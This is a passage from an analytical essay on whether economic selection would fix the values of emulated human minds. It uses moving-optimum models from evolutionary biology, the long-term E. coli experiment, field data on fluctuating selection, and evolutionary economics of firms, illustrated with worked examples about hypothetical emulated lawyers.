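All of the models rest on little evidence about what happens when the number of researchers suddenly jumps. The evidence on whether ideas get harder to find comes from a research workforce that has grown over decades. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) leaves to future work the task of measuring the returns to research away from steady growth.

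### Change per selection round

The improvement in methods between rounds of selection is a rough measure of how strong selection would have to be. The slow case assumes that methods improve by 3.5 per cent a month, the rate that resource limits would require. The fast case assumes that methods double in productivity every month on top of the growth in numbers, as they would if each doubling of researchers doubled productivity. Output would then at least quadruple each month. A round is taken to be either a yearly review or a judgement at the end of a forty-year career.

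| | One round per subjective year | One round per 40 subjective years |
|---|---|---|
| Methods improve 3.5% a month | 0.04% per round | 1.7% per round |
| Methods double every month | 0.8% per round | 40% per round |

For comparison, methods that improve by 2 per cent a year improve by 64 per cent in a human generation of 25 years. In the low case, at the top left, an emulation economy would go through more than a thousand times as many rounds of selection as humans do for the same amount of progress. In the high case, at the bottom right, it would go through about as many as humans do.

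The length of the round makes more difference than the pace of innovation. Going from slow to fast innovation multiplies the change per round by about 20, while going from a yearly review to a forty-year one multiplies it by 40. A research explosion could push the figures above the high case for a time, and tests at a million times human speed could push them below the low one. The table treats every improvement in methods as a change in what is profitable, but some improvements, such as cheaper hardware, could lower every emulation's costs equally and leave the ranking of lineages unchanged.

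The right-hand column probably applies more often than you would expect from how often firms review their staff. If some archived lineage already has the attitude a new task rewards, a firm can find that lineage and copy it within a subjective year or so. If none has, someone must first acquire the attitude through years of work and ageing, and even a firm that reviews its staff every day would have to wait.

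## How far selection lags behind a changing target

The number of selection rounds between inventions limits how much selection could happen, but the effect of each round matters too. If employers reviewed their lawyers every subjective year and each review barely changed the mix of lawyers, the lawyers' values could lag far behind those that paid best, even in a slowly changing economy. Biologists have studied the same problem in species whose climate is changing. Their standard tool is the moving-optimum model, which Michael Lynch, Russell Lande and Reinhard Bürger developed in the 1990s. *Rapid evolution of quantitative traits* (Kopp and Matuszewski, 2013) reviews the model and its later extensions.

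### The moving-optimum model

The model describes one trait that varies continuously, such as the date on which a bird lays its eggs. At any time one value of the trait is best, and individuals leave fewer offspring the further they are from it. The best value moves in one direction at a constant speed. The population's average follows it because individuals ahead of the average leave more offspring than those behind it.

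To apply this to emulations, let each selection round count as a generation, and let the trait be boldness in negotiation, which employers score in points. Suppose that legal software takes over more and more of the cautious work, so that slightly bolder lawyers pay best each round. Three quantities then matter:

- k is the number of points by which the best score rises per round.
- G is the heritable variance, the average squared distance between the lawyers' inherited scores and the mean score. If all the lawyers were copies of one person and had not diverged, G would be zero.
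- V measures how weak selection is. A lawyer d points away from the best score leaves e^(−d²/2V) times as many copies as a lawyer who has it. If V is 20, being 2 points off costs a lawyer about 10 per cent of her copies, and being 4.5 points off costs about 40 per cent.

If the scores follow a bell curve, a round of copying produces another bell curve with a slightly different centre. According to *Quantitative-Genetic Models and Changing Environments* (Bürger and Krall, 2004), the new average lies a fraction G/(G + V) of the way from the old average to the best score. When G is much smaller than V, this fraction is close to G/V. With G = 0.5 and V = 20, each round closes about 2.4 per cent of the gap.

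Now let the best score start to rise. At first the lawyers fit almost perfectly, so selection does very little and the best score pulls away from the average. But as the gap widens, each round recovers more points. The gap stops growing when selection recovers exactly as many points per round as the best score gains. If L is the lag at that stage, then

L × G/V = k, which gives L = k × V/G

From then on the average rises as fast as the best score but stays L points behind it. (Using the exact fraction would add one more k to the lag, which makes little difference.)

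A population that lags by L points leaves e^(−L²/2V) times as many copies as one with no lag, which is a loss of about L²/2V when the lag is small. Because the lag is proportional to the speed of change, k, doubling k quadruples this loss.

Suppose V is 20, the best score rises by 0.02 points a round, and two professions differ only in their heritable variance.

| | G = 0.5 | G = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
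| Steady lag | 0.8 points | 8 points |
| Copies left, compared with no lag | 98% | 20% |
| Rounds out of date | 40 | 400 |
| Fastest change the population could survive | 0.11 points a round | 0.011 points a round |

Technology changes at the same speed for both professions, but the one with less heritable variation ends up ten times as far behind. The other would lag just as far if technology changed ten times faster. How far an economy is from selection equilibrium therefore depends as much on the supply of heritable variation as on the speed of change.

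The third row is the lag divided by k, which is V/G rounds and does not depend on the speed of change. Faster innovation would put the lawyers further from what pays best, but they would still suit the conditions of 40 rounds ago. If employers held one round every subjective year, those 40 years would be about half the time the economy takes to double in Hanson's scenario. The second profession's 400 rounds would span nearly five doublings.

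The lag also takes about V/G rounds to reach two-thirds of its final size. If a round took a whole forty-year career, 40 rounds would last 1,600 subjective years. Hanson expects the entire era to last about that long, so the lag would still be about a third short of its final size when the era ended.

### When the population cannot keep up

The last row of the table concerns survival. Each individual in the model can leave only a limited number of offspring, so a population that lags too far behind starts to shrink. If r is the growth rate of a perfectly fitted population, the fastest change it can survive is about G × √(2r/V). The table uses r = 0.5, so a perfectly fitted lawyer would leave about 1.6 copies per round.

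The second profession would therefore never reach its lag of 8 points. Its best score rises by 0.02 points a round, nearly twice the fastest rate it can survive. After about 330 rounds the lag would pass 4.5 points and the number of lawyers would start to fall. In a biological population, as Bürger and Krall explain, this decline reduces variation further, which increases the lag, and extinction follows quickly.

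Real species seem to have low limits of this kind. Kopp and Matuszewski think that genetic change can rarely exceed about a tenth of a standard deviation per generation for more than a few generations, which is close to the first profession's limit of 0.11 points. *Quantitative-genetic analysis of directional adaptation suggests low maximum sustainable rates of change* reports a median of 0.056 standard deviations per generation across its model populations, and a median time to extinction of 141 generations. Faster change is possible for a short time. During one drought, the average beak size in a population of Darwin's finches rose by 0.66 standard deviations, but 85 per cent of the birds died.

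Emulations could probably withstand such losses more easily, since an employer could shut down most of the lawyers and rebuild the profession from the rest within hours. But if each lawyer could leave a million copies per round instead of 1.6, r would rise from 0.5 to about 14, and the fastest survivable change would rise only about fivefold. Five times as much heritable variation would have the same effect.

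Extinction would also work differently for lawyers than for finches. Kopp and Matuszewski stress that evolution depends on how individuals compare with one another, while survival depends on how well they do in absolute terms. If every available lawyer were equally too timid, clients who needed contracts would still have to hire one, and fees would rise until they covered the cost of a copy. The profession would die out only if clients could turn to something else, such as software that did the whole job. Until then, a large lag would make contracts expensive.

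### Where emulations would depart from the model

The model describes large populations with plenty of variation, in which nobody decides who reproduces. Emulations would differ in all of these respects, and some of the differences would increase the lag while others would reduce it.

Exact copying would increase the lag, because selection removes variation along with the lineages that do badly, and exact copies don't replace it. *Adaptive and demographic responses of plankton populations to environmental change* (Lynch, Gabriel and Wood 1991) models organisms that reproduce asexually. In the model, selection reduces the variance G by about G²/V per unit of time, however far the population is from its target, and only mutation adds any back. If mutation adds M in the same time, the variance settles at √(M × V). The first profession would need M = 0.0125 to keep its variance at 0.5, while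 the second would need only a hundredth of that.

Lynch and colleagues also roughly estimated that a population of asexual water fleas following a moving target would be about 250 days, or 25 generations, behind it. They cautioned that they had data for very few traits and species. Still, their estimate suggests that the 40 rounds of the first profession are not an unreasonable guess for a population with a good supply of mutations.

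If copies were exact, M would be zero. If the first profession started with a variance of 0.5 and received no new variation, its variance would halve in 40 rounds and fall to 0.05 in 360. By then the lawyers would be about 4 points behind instead of 0.8. The gap would keep widening, with the average rising only about half as fast as the best score, because a lineage's share depends equally on its results in every past round. The average lawyer would therefore suit the average of all past conditions. The same handicap kept Omar's lineage behind Ruth's for 200 days after the new drafting tool arrived.

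In practice, copies would diverge as they worked and aged, and an employer who copied an experienced lawyer would also copy whatever had changed in her. These inherited changes would act like mutation unless owners kept going back to the original file. Lynch and colleagues show that variation can build up even from a single clone. With the first profession's figures, variation would reach half its final level in 22 rounds and 95 per cent in 73.

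Having few lineages would also limit how far selection could follow the target. A bell curve always has a few individuals far out in its tails, but Hanson expects most emulations to descend from about a thousand people, and a given trade might draw on only a handful of them. Suppose the boldest available lawyer scores 9 points. Once the ideal score passes 9, the lag grows by the full 0.02 points each round, no matter how strictly employers select, until somebody scans a bolder lawyer or an existing one becomes bolder. Making a million copies of the same lawyer doesn't help, because the copies are all about equally bold.

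Large sexual populations can partly escape this limit. Kopp and Matuszewski report that when the best value starts to move, heritable variance can rise up to fourfold in populations with an effective size above 5,000, as rare gene variants become common. The increase is negligible below an effective size of about 200 to 300, and in simulations of asexual populations it was almost absent. Sex helps by combining useful variants that arose in different individuals. Emulations could not do this by copying alone. Ruth's stamina and Omar's fresh mind would stay in separate people unless firms learned to exchange parts of minds, as Bostrom thought they might.

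Because each lineage is copied whole, selection for one trait would also change others. Biologists describe a mild form of this, in which a trait whose best value stays fixed can end up permanently away from it because the best value of a genetically linked trait is moving. Kopp and Matuszewski call this the "flying-kite effect" because the population rises above the line along which its target travels, and then runs parallel to it. Among a handful of lineages the link would be complete, so an employer who wanted the boldest lawyer would also get her religion and her taste in music.

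The largest departure from the model is that lenders and employers would choose deliberately, which would shorten the lag. In the model, each round closes only a small fraction of the gap because moderately ill-suited individuals still leave nearly as many copies as well-suited ones. An employer who tested every lineage could copy only the one nearest the best score and close almost the whole gap in one round. The lag would then be the distance to the nearest available candidate, plus however far the best score moved during testing. Employers could also bring back an archived lineage after years out of use, whereas a gene variant that dies out is gone. They could even choose lawyers for the conditions they expected in ten years, which natural selection cannot do, though a wrong forecast would make the fit worse.

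Deliberate choice works best when the archive is large and a test can reveal the trait quickly. But choosing strictly would use up variation sooner. Bürger and Krall found a similar trade-off when they simulated natural selection towards a moving target. Populations fell far behind when selection was very weak, and lost most of the variation they needed to keep following the target when it was very strong. They survived longest when selection was strong but not extreme.

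Emulations could also learn, which in the model reduces the part of the change that selection has to follow. Biologists call it plasticity when an individual changes with its surroundings but its genes stay the same. If a timid lawyer could learn four-fifths of the extra boldness that clients wanted, selection would have to supply only the remaining fifth. The lag would be a fifth of what it would be without learning, and the loss from it a twenty-fifth. Her underlying attitude would also be under much less pressure to change, since she could earn nearly as much as a naturally bold lawyer.

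This assumes a single target, but most lawyers would do several kinds of work. Chaturvedi and Chatterjee (2025), in *Evolutionary Adaptation in Heterogeneous and Changing Environments*, simulated organisms that meet two environments, one fixed and one moving. While the best trait values for the two environments were close together, a compromise between them did best. As they moved apart, the organisms had to specialise. Organisms that met the fixed environment often enough adapted to it and stopped following the moving one, where they continued to do badly. How often they had to meet the fixed environment depended on how strong selection was in each. So lawyers' values might settle even while part of their work kept changing, if the rest stayed the same and paid well enough.

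### Bacteria that keep improving in a constant environment

If the best value doesn't move, the lag in the model shrinks towards zero. But a long-running experiment with the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* suggests that real asexual populations might not stop evolving even then.

The experiment began in 1988 with 12 populations grown from one ancestral strain (*Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments*). Each day researchers move 1 per cent of every culture into fresh liquid, where the bacteria multiply about a hundredfold (6.6 generations) until the glucose runs out. The liquid and the temperature stay the same throughout (Lenski, Wiser and colleagues, 2015, *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*). Every 500 generations the researchers freeze a sample of each population. The frozen bacteria stay alive, so the researchers can grow evolved bacteria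 and their ancestors in the same flask and compare how fast they multiply. The ratio of the two growth rates is the evolved population's relative fitness.

In 2013 Michael Wiser, Noah Ribeck and Richard Lenski fitted two curves to the first 50,000 generations of data: a hyperbola, which approaches a ceiling of about 1.7 times the ancestor's fitness, and a power law, which rises more and more slowly but has no ceiling. Both fitted well, but the power law fitted much better. When fitted only to early data, such as the first 20,000 generations, the power law predicted later fitness accurately, while the hyperbola repeatedly underestimated it.

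Lenski and colleagues then tested both curves on 10,000 further generations. They took samples from nine of the populations at 40,000, 50,000 and 60,000 generations and ran more than 1,100 competitions against a bacterium from generation 40,000. They left out the other three because the standard test did not work on them. Fitness rose in all nine, by an average of 5.1 per cent over the 20,000 generations. The hyperbola had predicted 1.3 per cent and the power law 3.9 per cent.

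These results show that improvement can go on for a very long time, and that it becomes very slow. According to the fitted power law, the bacteria were 26 per cent fitter than their ancestor after 2,000 generations and 72 per cent fitter after 60,000. A further gain of 10 per cent would take until about generation 164,000, or another 43 years at the laboratory's pace. The results do not prove that there is no ceiling, because a high enough ceiling would have no detectable effect in 60,000 generations.

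*What is adaptation by natural selection?* explains that two effects together are enough to produce this pattern in a simple model. First, bacteria in these flasks do not exchange genes, so when useful mutations occur in two different cells, their descendants compete, and one mutation usually drives out the other instead of combining with it. Second, a given mutation tends to help less in bacteria that are already fit. New improvements therefore keep appearing, but they spread slowly and each one adds less.

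The supply of variation mattered here too. Several populations evolved much higher mutation rates and improved faster, as the model had predicted. Lenski and colleagues also found small but persistent differences in fitness among the 12 populations, which mutation rates only partly explained. One population had evolved the ability to feed on citrate, a chemical that had been in the liquid from the start but that none of the others could use.

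### What follows for copied minds

The argument for quick settling concludes that selection soon reaches a state in which no available variant would gain share. The bacteria have not reached such a state after tens of thousands of generations under unchanging conditions, because mutation keeps producing slightly fitter variants. By analogy, freezing technology would not by itself bring an emulation economy to selection equilibrium. If copies kept diverging as they aged, or if engineers kept altering them, somebody might always find a slightly more profitable version.

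But a population can be close to equilibrium even if it never stops changing. The bacteria gained 5 per cent in their last 20,000 generations, so throughout that period they were close to the best that the next few thousand generations would produce. The second profession in the table, by contrast, had reached only a fifth of its potential because its target kept moving. The experiment therefore supports the claim that selection might never finish, but not the claim that workers would remain badly suited to their work.

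The emulation era might also be too short to compare with the bacteria's generation 60,000. One round of selection per subjective year would give only one or two thousand rounds, and over a similar number of generations the bacteria were still improving in large steps. Employers who chose a lineage every subjective day would complete several hundred thousand rounds, but few of those rounds would include a new variant. The bacteria also started as a single strain and had to wait for mutations, whereas lenders could pick from millions of different people from the start. Most of the early gains among emulations would probably come from this initial choice, and could end much sooner than the bacteria's.

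The bacteria's fitness is also a single number, to which any trait can contribute. A lineage of emulated lawyers could become more profitable by using less memory or drafting faster, without any change in its values. Those values could still spread by accident. If one copy of Ines found a much better way of drafting and only her own copies inherited it, her lineage might take over the profession, and her politics would spread with it. The next discovery might come from a lineage with opposite politics, so the profession's values would keep changing without converging, even though clients never cared about them. In the bacterial experiment, a useful mutation always spreads along with the cell's other traits, because only that cell's descendants inherit it. Lawyers can also teach one another, and a method that Ines taught her rivals would spread without her politics.

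## Which demands innovation changes and which it leaves alone

In his book, Hanson expects that in the distant future, when inventors have found nearly every useful method, our descendants will be very well adapted to the "stable components of their environment". Some components can be stable long before invention stops. An emulated lawyer might face new software every year but always have to pay for her hardware, and selection could adapt her lineage to that expense even if it never adapted it to the software. The fourth premise of the moving-target claim is that new technology changes which values are advantageous, not just which skills, but there is little reason to believe this for some values.

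### Demands of one trade and demands of every trade

Some of what an employer wants depends on the job. A litigator may need to enjoy conflict and a mediator to dislike it. A proofreader's tolerance for tedium would be wasted on a comedy writer. New tools can remove such a demand or reverse it, as the drafting tool did when it made clients prefer Omar's rested mind to Ruth's long day. But employers in almost every trade would want the following:

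- **Low running cost.** Every emulation needs hardware, energy and cooling, so one that uses less of them is cheaper whatever its job. This is partly a matter of values, since tastes cost money too.
- **Consent to copying.** A lineage that refuses copies cannot grow, however good its work.
- **Long hours.** An emulation that occupies hardware all day costs the same whether it works or rests.
- **Acceptance of an early end.** Hanson expects most emulations at any one time to be short-lived copies that do a task of a few hours and then stop, or retire to a much slower speed. A lineage that dreads this can't take such work.
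- **Reliability.** Clients in any trade want work that arrives when the worker promised it.

The Econlib post bases one of its objections to Hanson's method on these demands. Hanson infers a great deal about emulations from how people usually behave. The post argues that if employers copied only a hand-picked few, they would choose the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics with hardly any private life, so everyone else's behaviour would tell us little about emulations. According to the post, this is reassuring because such docile workers would never threaten humanity. Plumbing firms and law firms would both find docility useful, so an invention that moved emulations from plumbing to legal work would not weaken selection for it.

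Selection for the demands that tasks share could therefore continue in the same direction even as the tasks themselves change. It might be weak, though, compared with selection for emulations that happen to suit the work currently in demand.

### A small steady advantage against large random ones

Suppose Petra and Samuel are lawyers, each with a lineage of copies. Petra is slightly more willing to be copied, which alone makes her lineage grow about 1 per cent more than his in each selection round, an advantage of 0.01. The work also changes every round, sometimes suiting her patience and sometimes his daring, which typically shifts their relative growth by 0.1 in either direction.

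In a single round, nobody would notice Petra's steady advantage. But it adds up in proportion to the number of rounds, whereas the random swings partly cancel and their typical total grows only with the square root of that number. After n rounds, the two parts are

steady part = 0.01 × n

typical total of the swings = 0.1 × √n

| Rounds | Steady part | Typical total of the swings | Chance that Petra's lineage has gained on Samuel's |
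|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0.24 | 0.49 | 69% |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 84% |
| 12,000 | 120 | 11 | almost 100% |

These totals are logarithms, so a total of 1 means Petra's lineage has grown 2.7 times as much as Samuel's, and a total of 120 means there are no Samuels left. The two parts are equal after (0.1/0.01)² = 100 rounds.

Hanson's era would contain 24 rounds if lenders re-sorted the lineages once per doubling for two calendar years, and 12,000 if they did so every subjective month for one calendar year. Lenders could apparently make the common demands prevail just by holding more reviews.

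That is a mistake, because the calculation assumes that the work changes between one review and the next. Suppose it changes only once per doubling. A month of calendar time is about a thousand subjective months, so the same conditions would then favour the same lineage for a thousand monthly reviews in a row. In a calendar year there would be only twelve independent swings, each worth 0.1 × 1,000 = 100, and their typical total would be about 346. The steady part would still be 120. (A swing that lasted so long would wipe out the losing lineage, unless somebody had kept a backup.)

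Petra therefore needs about 100 changes in the work, however many reviews lenders hold between them. At one change per doubling, that would take more than eight calendar years, much longer than the era. Over 24 changes, a steady advantage would have to be at least a fifth as large as the usual swing to match the combined effect of the swings.

If inventions arrived ten times per subjective year and favoured different temperaments at random, 100 changes would take only a subjective decade, and the demands common to all of them would soon dominate selection. Rapid innovation keeps values unsettled only if each change lasts long enough to alter which lineages are most common, or if successive changes push in the same direction.

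Petra's and Samuel's copies would probably also work in more than one trade. If each lineage served 100 trades whose conditions changed independently, good luck in some would offset bad luck in others, and the overall swing would shrink from 0.1 to about 0.01. Petra's steady advantage would then match that swing from the first round. The effects of an invention that changed every trade in the same way, such as a cheap assistant that took over all routine paperwork, would not average out.

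### Does selection in the wild keep changing direction?

Biologists have asked the same question about animals and plants, whose conditions vary from year to year. They usually measure selection on a trait as a gradient. *Synthetic analyses of phenotypic selection in natural populations* (Kingsolver, Diamond and colleagues, 2012) reports that the median size of published gradients is 0.16. A gradient of 0.16 means that an individual one standard deviation above the average leaves about 16 per cent more offspring than an average one.

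The dispute began when Siepielski, DiBattista and Carlson (2009), in *It's about time*, collected studies that had measured selection in the same wild population in more than one year. For an earlier conference version (Carlson, Siepielski and DiBattista 2009), they searched 1,569 studies from 25 journals and found suitable data covering 2 to 45 years. The published database contained 5,519 estimates from 89 studies. Selection often varied considerably in strength between years and frequently changed direction.

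They also warned that chance might exaggerate this variation. Each yearly estimate comes from a limited number of animals, so it can differ a good deal from the true value. If the true gradient were 0.16 every year and the estimates had a standard error of 0.15, about one estimate in seven would be negative, and selection would seem to reverse every few years although it never changed.

Morrissey and Hadfield (2012), in *Directional selection in temporally replicated studies is remarkably consistent*, reanalysed the same database with methods that separate the spread of the true values from the spread of the estimates. They found that selection hardly varied over time in strength or direction. They still suspected that variation might matter in nature, and thought there were good reasons why it might not appear in these data. Two of the three people who created the original database co-wrote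 Kingsolver's review, in which they accept that the evidence for frequent reversals is limited. The review also describes a calculation in which reversals, in most cases, made little difference to the total selection that traits had experienced over time.

In a later study, *Fluctuating optimum and temporally variable selection on breeding date* (2020), de Villemereuil, Charmantier and colleagues went back to records of individual animals from 39 populations of 21 species, 13 of birds and 8 of mammals, over periods of 9 to 63 years. For each population, they estimated how the best breeding date varied from year to year and how steeply breeding success fell on either side of it. Their statistical model separated measurement error from real movement of the best date.

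Conditions did fluctuate. Models in which the best breeding date, or the benefit of breeding early, varied between years received 78 per cent of the statistical support for birds and 66 per cent for mammals. But the fluctuations mostly changed the strength of selection, not its direction. In 49 per cent of the datasets, there was strong support for no reversal at all, and reversals were frequent only where average selection was close to zero.

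The birds' average gradient was −0.17, meaning that selection favored earlier breeding, and its standard deviation from year to year was 0.047. The steady part was thus more than three times the typical swing, and outweighed it from the first year. For mammals the average was −0.087 and the standard deviation 0.15, which would make the two parts equal after about three years. However, the mammals' average could not be distinguished from zero, and if it really was zero, the steady part would never outweigh the swings. As a rough comparison, the invented figures for the two lawyers, Petra and Samuel, have swings ten times the steady advantage, so they support the moving-target claim much more strongly than the bird results do.

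Selection stayed steady while the best breeding date kept moving, mostly because breeding success fell only slightly when birds bred somewhat too early or too late. Individuals that bred in successive years also tended to shift their dates in the same direction as the best date, though the correlation was only 0.25.

Selection does reverse direction in some species. *Integrating viability and fecundity selection* notes that selection on the beaks of Darwin's finches swung back and forth over three decades. In *Spatially and temporally varying selection influence species boundaries in two sympatric Mimulus*, a field experiment on two kinds of monkeyflower, one analysis showed selection in meadows favouring tall, early-flowering plants in 2013 and short, late-flowering ones in 2019. That analysis compares only two years, and the paper describes the direction as largely the same overall. An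 earlier review, *Fluctuating selection*, gives more support to reversals. In most of its cases, the variation in selection over time was larger than the average strength of selection, but the review lists sampling error as a serious concern. *The magnitude of selection on growth varies among years*, a study of nestlings of a subarctic seabird, supports the pattern of changing strength and constant direction.

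Species in nature even seem to face some common demands. Kingsolver and colleagues found that selection tends to favour larger bodies and earlier seasonal timing across many species, while average selection on other traits was closer to zero. They caution that being well fed may make an animal larger, quicker to breed and able to raise more young, in which case size and timing contribute less to its reproductive success than they appear to.

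Employers would face the same problem. If cheerful lawyers bring in more money, it may be because their clients are pleasant. In that case, a lender who finances copies of the cheerful lawyers and sends them to unpleasant clients would gain nothing by selecting them.

Steady selection doesn't show that a population has reached equilibrium, either. The birds in the 2020 study bred too late year after year. De Villemereuil and colleagues suggest that a warming climate may keep moving the best date earlier, with the birds lagging behind. If so, selection keeps favoring earlier breeding because the birds never catch up with the moving optimum. The field evidence thus counts against the idea that emulations' values would constantly swing between opposites, but not against the idea that emulations would always lag somewhat behind what selection favors.

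Weather is also a poor model for technological change, because a cold spring often follows a warm one but firms rarely forget an invention. Inventions may therefore produce long swings and lasting trends more often than the year-to-year fluctuations that birds experience.

### How technology could change the common demands

So far the common demands have been treated as fixed, but new methods could change them too. Long hours are one example. At $90 a day for hardware, each of Ruth's fourteen working hours costs $6.43 and each of Omar's ten costs $9. But if firms could rent hardware by the hour at the same rate, $3.75, and copying cost almost nothing, a firm could turn one rested Omar into a thousand each morning, as Hanson's plumber does with himself. Each copy would work for two hours and then stop.

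An hour of legal work now costs about $3.80, including a share of the original Omar's day. Ruth's copies would cost the same, so her stamina no longer earns her anything. The advantage now goes to lineages that agree to stop after two hours, which can undercut Ruth's fourteen-hour day by about 40 per cent.

This arrangement suits jobs that a fresh copy can start and finish alone. In a comment under the Econlib post, Hanson pointed out that workers in many jobs learn useful things over time about their customers, tools and suppliers. A copy that stops after two hours loses what it has learned, so people who can keep going would still have an advantage in those jobs.

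Better monitoring could let clients get reliable work from workers who aren't honest. Clients value an honest lawyer partly because they can't watch everything she does. Bostrom discusses a similar difficulty in verifying wealth and ability, which people often demonstrate through costly displays. He notes that professional lenders rely more on bank statements than on designer suits, and suggests that auditing firms might verify a claimed attribute by inspecting a mind directly.

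The effect on values would depend on what the auditors could see. If they saw only conduct, a lawyer who would steal given the chance would be almost as useful as one who wouldn't. Suppose honesty had given lineages a steady advantage of 0.01 per round, all of it from avoiding thefts that clients would have missed, and monitoring now prevents 99 per cent of those thefts. The advantage drops to 0.0001. With swings of 0.1, honest lineages would need a million changes in the work, instead of 100, before their honesty outweighed luck. They would still have an advantage, but one too small to affect which lineages survived.

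If auditors could read motives, they could certify that a lawyer was honest, and clients could pay more for her wherever conduct was hard to watch. Selection for inner honesty might then be much stronger than it has ever been among humans. Watching conduct and inspecting motives would both count as better monitoring, but they would push values in opposite directions.

A change in the common demands need not unsettle values for long, however, because plenty of people may already meet the new demand. Bostrom thinks we can safely assume that some people alive today would make many copies of themselves if they could, and would happily give up leisure to have more copies. The more common such attitudes are, the less selection it takes to obtain them.

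Suppose a million people volunteer for scanning and employers want a thousand lineages. If half the volunteers accept copying at low pay, and half of those accept an early end, 250,000 candidates remain, and employers can still choose the most skilled 1 in 250. If only 1 in 100 volunteers accepts copying at low pay, and 1 in 100 of those accepts an early end, only 100 candidates remain. Employers would then have to relax their terms or accept less skilled workers. Nobody knows the true proportions, because no one has yet faced the choice.

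In the generous case, a single round of selection could settle attitudes to copying and ending. The surviving lineages would no longer differ in these attitudes, so their growth would depend on how well they suited the current work, and temperaments for particular trades would keep changing. Running cost and reliability would probably take longer to settle, because a lineage can nearly always become slightly cheaper or more dependable, much as the bacteria in Lenski's flasks kept evolving small improvements.

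### If employers no longer need whole minds

Employers would stop searching an archive for the right people if they no longer wanted whole people. This could happen if firms learned to isolate mental modules and rent them out, as in Bostrom's scenario "The Mindless Outsourcers". The modules may need training before they can communicate, and those that follow a common standard can work with more partners and earn more, which encourages standardisation.

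Uploads then begin to outsource whatever others do better, and one might even rent an executive module to make decisions about her own life. Others might prefer to do all this themselves, like people who grow vegetables as a hobby, but they would be less efficient and would lose out over time.

In such an economy, most of the common demands would no longer apply. An arithmetic module doesn't have to agree to be copied, and it doesn't get tired or mind being switched off. Modules would still compete on cost and reliability, but that competition would no longer select lineages for their attitudes. Ruth's descendants might be perfectly adapted to being a lawyer in an economy that no longer needed lawyers.

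Bostrom worries that the result, however complex, might contain no conscious beings. He contrasts it with "All-Work-And-No-Fun", a scenario in which conscious workers survive but spend their lives on repetitive drudgery, because humour, love and play no longer help anyone compete. Constant common demands would lead roughly to this scenario if they were harsh enough, whereas outsourcing would remove the workers who face those demands.

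Bostrom also gives a reason why whole minds might survive. A mathematics module might have to be tailored to a particular language module, and both to the executive module that directs them. Standardising the modules might then be almost unworkable, and the most efficient bundle could be about as large as a human mind. But he sees no compelling reason to be confident of this. Human-type minds may be the best design only for biological brains, because nobody can copy the parts of those brains separately or connect them to other brains at high bandwidth.

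How soon this could happen depends on how hard it is to separate the parts of a mind. Researchers could emulate a brain without knowing how its parts produce thought, so the first to do it might not know which parts they could remove. When a commenter under the Econlib post proposed keeping the intellect and eliminating self-awareness, Hanson replied that we know of no such part that could be removed while the rest kept working. The commenter answered that he could not imagine anyone emulating a whole brain without coming to understand its components far better, especially with an unlimited supply of minds to experiment on.

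The commenter's point is stronger because such experiments would need only computers, so fast researchers could run them at their own speed. Even if they took 500 subjective years to learn how to separate the modules, only six calendar months would pass. The demands that had stayed the same through every earlier change of task might then disappear within one doubling of the economy.

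## What firms and industrial-era cultures show about selection under fast change

Nobody can observe a population of emulations, but selection can act on firms and human cultures because they differ from one another and pass on habits, and some grow while others disappear. Both have also gone through two centuries of rapid technological change, so their history is the nearest thing to a test of whether selection can keep up with changing conditions.

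### Why markets might select good firms

In 1950 the economist Armen Alchian argued that economists could predict how firms behave even if no manager knew how to maximise profit. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which had petrol stations. An economist who knew which road had them could predict that everyone still driving a day later would be on it. Similarly, firms that happen on profitable methods stay in business. Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that businessmen need not make the calculations in economists' models, because those who strayed far from the most profitable course would soon go out of business.

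In the second stage of Alchian's story, the petrol moves to another road. Travellers stranded there can drive again, so the pattern of traffic changes although nobody has changed course. Something similar happened when the drafting tool arrived and the work began to suit Omar's temperament instead of Ruth's. This kind of change depends on there still being stranded travellers on the new road. Failed firms usually disband, so new firms often have to reinvent what they knew, whereas an archive could keep an unwanted lineage for as long as someone paid for the storage.

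Neither Alchian nor Friedman said much about how long selection among firms takes. If the conditions for survival change quickly, many firms will be poorly adapted at any given time, and some that fail will have made sensible decisions.

### Firms as bundles of slow-changing routines

The economist Sidney Winter examined the argument in 1964 and found that competition alone was not enough to support it. A firm that earns a good profit this year has to behave in much the same way next year, or the profit comes from a method it no longer uses. It must also use the profit to grow. If the owner of the best-run bakery in town is content with one shop, her methods will not take over the trade.

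Winter and Richard Nelson developed these points in their 1982 book *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change*. They described a firm as a set of routines (how it hires, sets prices, schedules its machines) that persist from year to year and play roughly the part that genes play in biology. To show what follows, they simulated an economy of 35 firms. Each firm has some capital and a technique, which fixes how much labour and capital it needs per unit of output. In each period the simulation goes through these steps:

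1. The firms produce as much as their capital allows, and the wage depends on how much labour they want to hire between them.
2. Firms that earn at least 16 per cent on their capital keep their technique. The others look for a new one, either by trying something close to what they already do or by copying another firm.
3. A searching firm adopts what it finds only if the new technique would be cheaper at the current wage.
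4. Firms put the profit left after dividends into new capital, while some of their old capital wears out.

Nelson and Winter compared their simulation's results with American data for 1909 to 1949. Simulated output per worker, capital per worker and wages all rose much as they had in reality. Yet the simulated firms were never all using the best technique, and none was maximising anything. An economy's totals can therefore grow smoothly while its firms remain far from equilibrium.

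In the simulation, the techniques that selection favours change partly because of the firms themselves. As firms become more productive, they bid up the wage, and labour-intensive techniques become unprofitable. This effect would be weak in an emulation economy, where copying would hold wages near subsistence, so most of the change would have to come from new tasks and new tools.

Nelson and Winter also stressed that selection can test a routine only under conditions that have actually occurred. A firm that handles shortages badly can prosper for decades if there are no shortages. They concluded that we should not expect firms to be ideally adapted to the present when conditions keep changing in one direction. In the lawyers' case, a lender would learn almost nothing from years of strict selection for routine drafting about who would be good at the work that came afterwards.

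### What the data on plants and firms show

Factories making the same thing differ widely in efficiency, which they would not if competition quickly removed inefficient producers. *What Determines Productivity?* (Syverson 2010) surveys the evidence on total factor productivity, the amount a plant makes from a given quantity of labour, capital and materials. Within a typical narrowly defined American manufacturing industry, the plant at the 90th percentile makes 1.92 times as much from the same measured inputs as the plant at the 10th percentile. *The Sources and Consequences of Productivity Differences* (Syverson 2012) notes that these industries can be as specific as saw blades. In China and India the ratio averages more than five to one.

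Some of this productivity gap is mismeasurement. Productivity is the output that measured inputs don't explain, so a plant with better-trained workers or newer machines than its records show will look more productive than it is. Many plants also leave blanks or make mistakes in their census returns, and the way statisticians fill in or correct them changes the gap considerably. But Foster, Grim and colleagues (2015) estimated productivity by several popular methods and found a large gap with every one, though its size varied.

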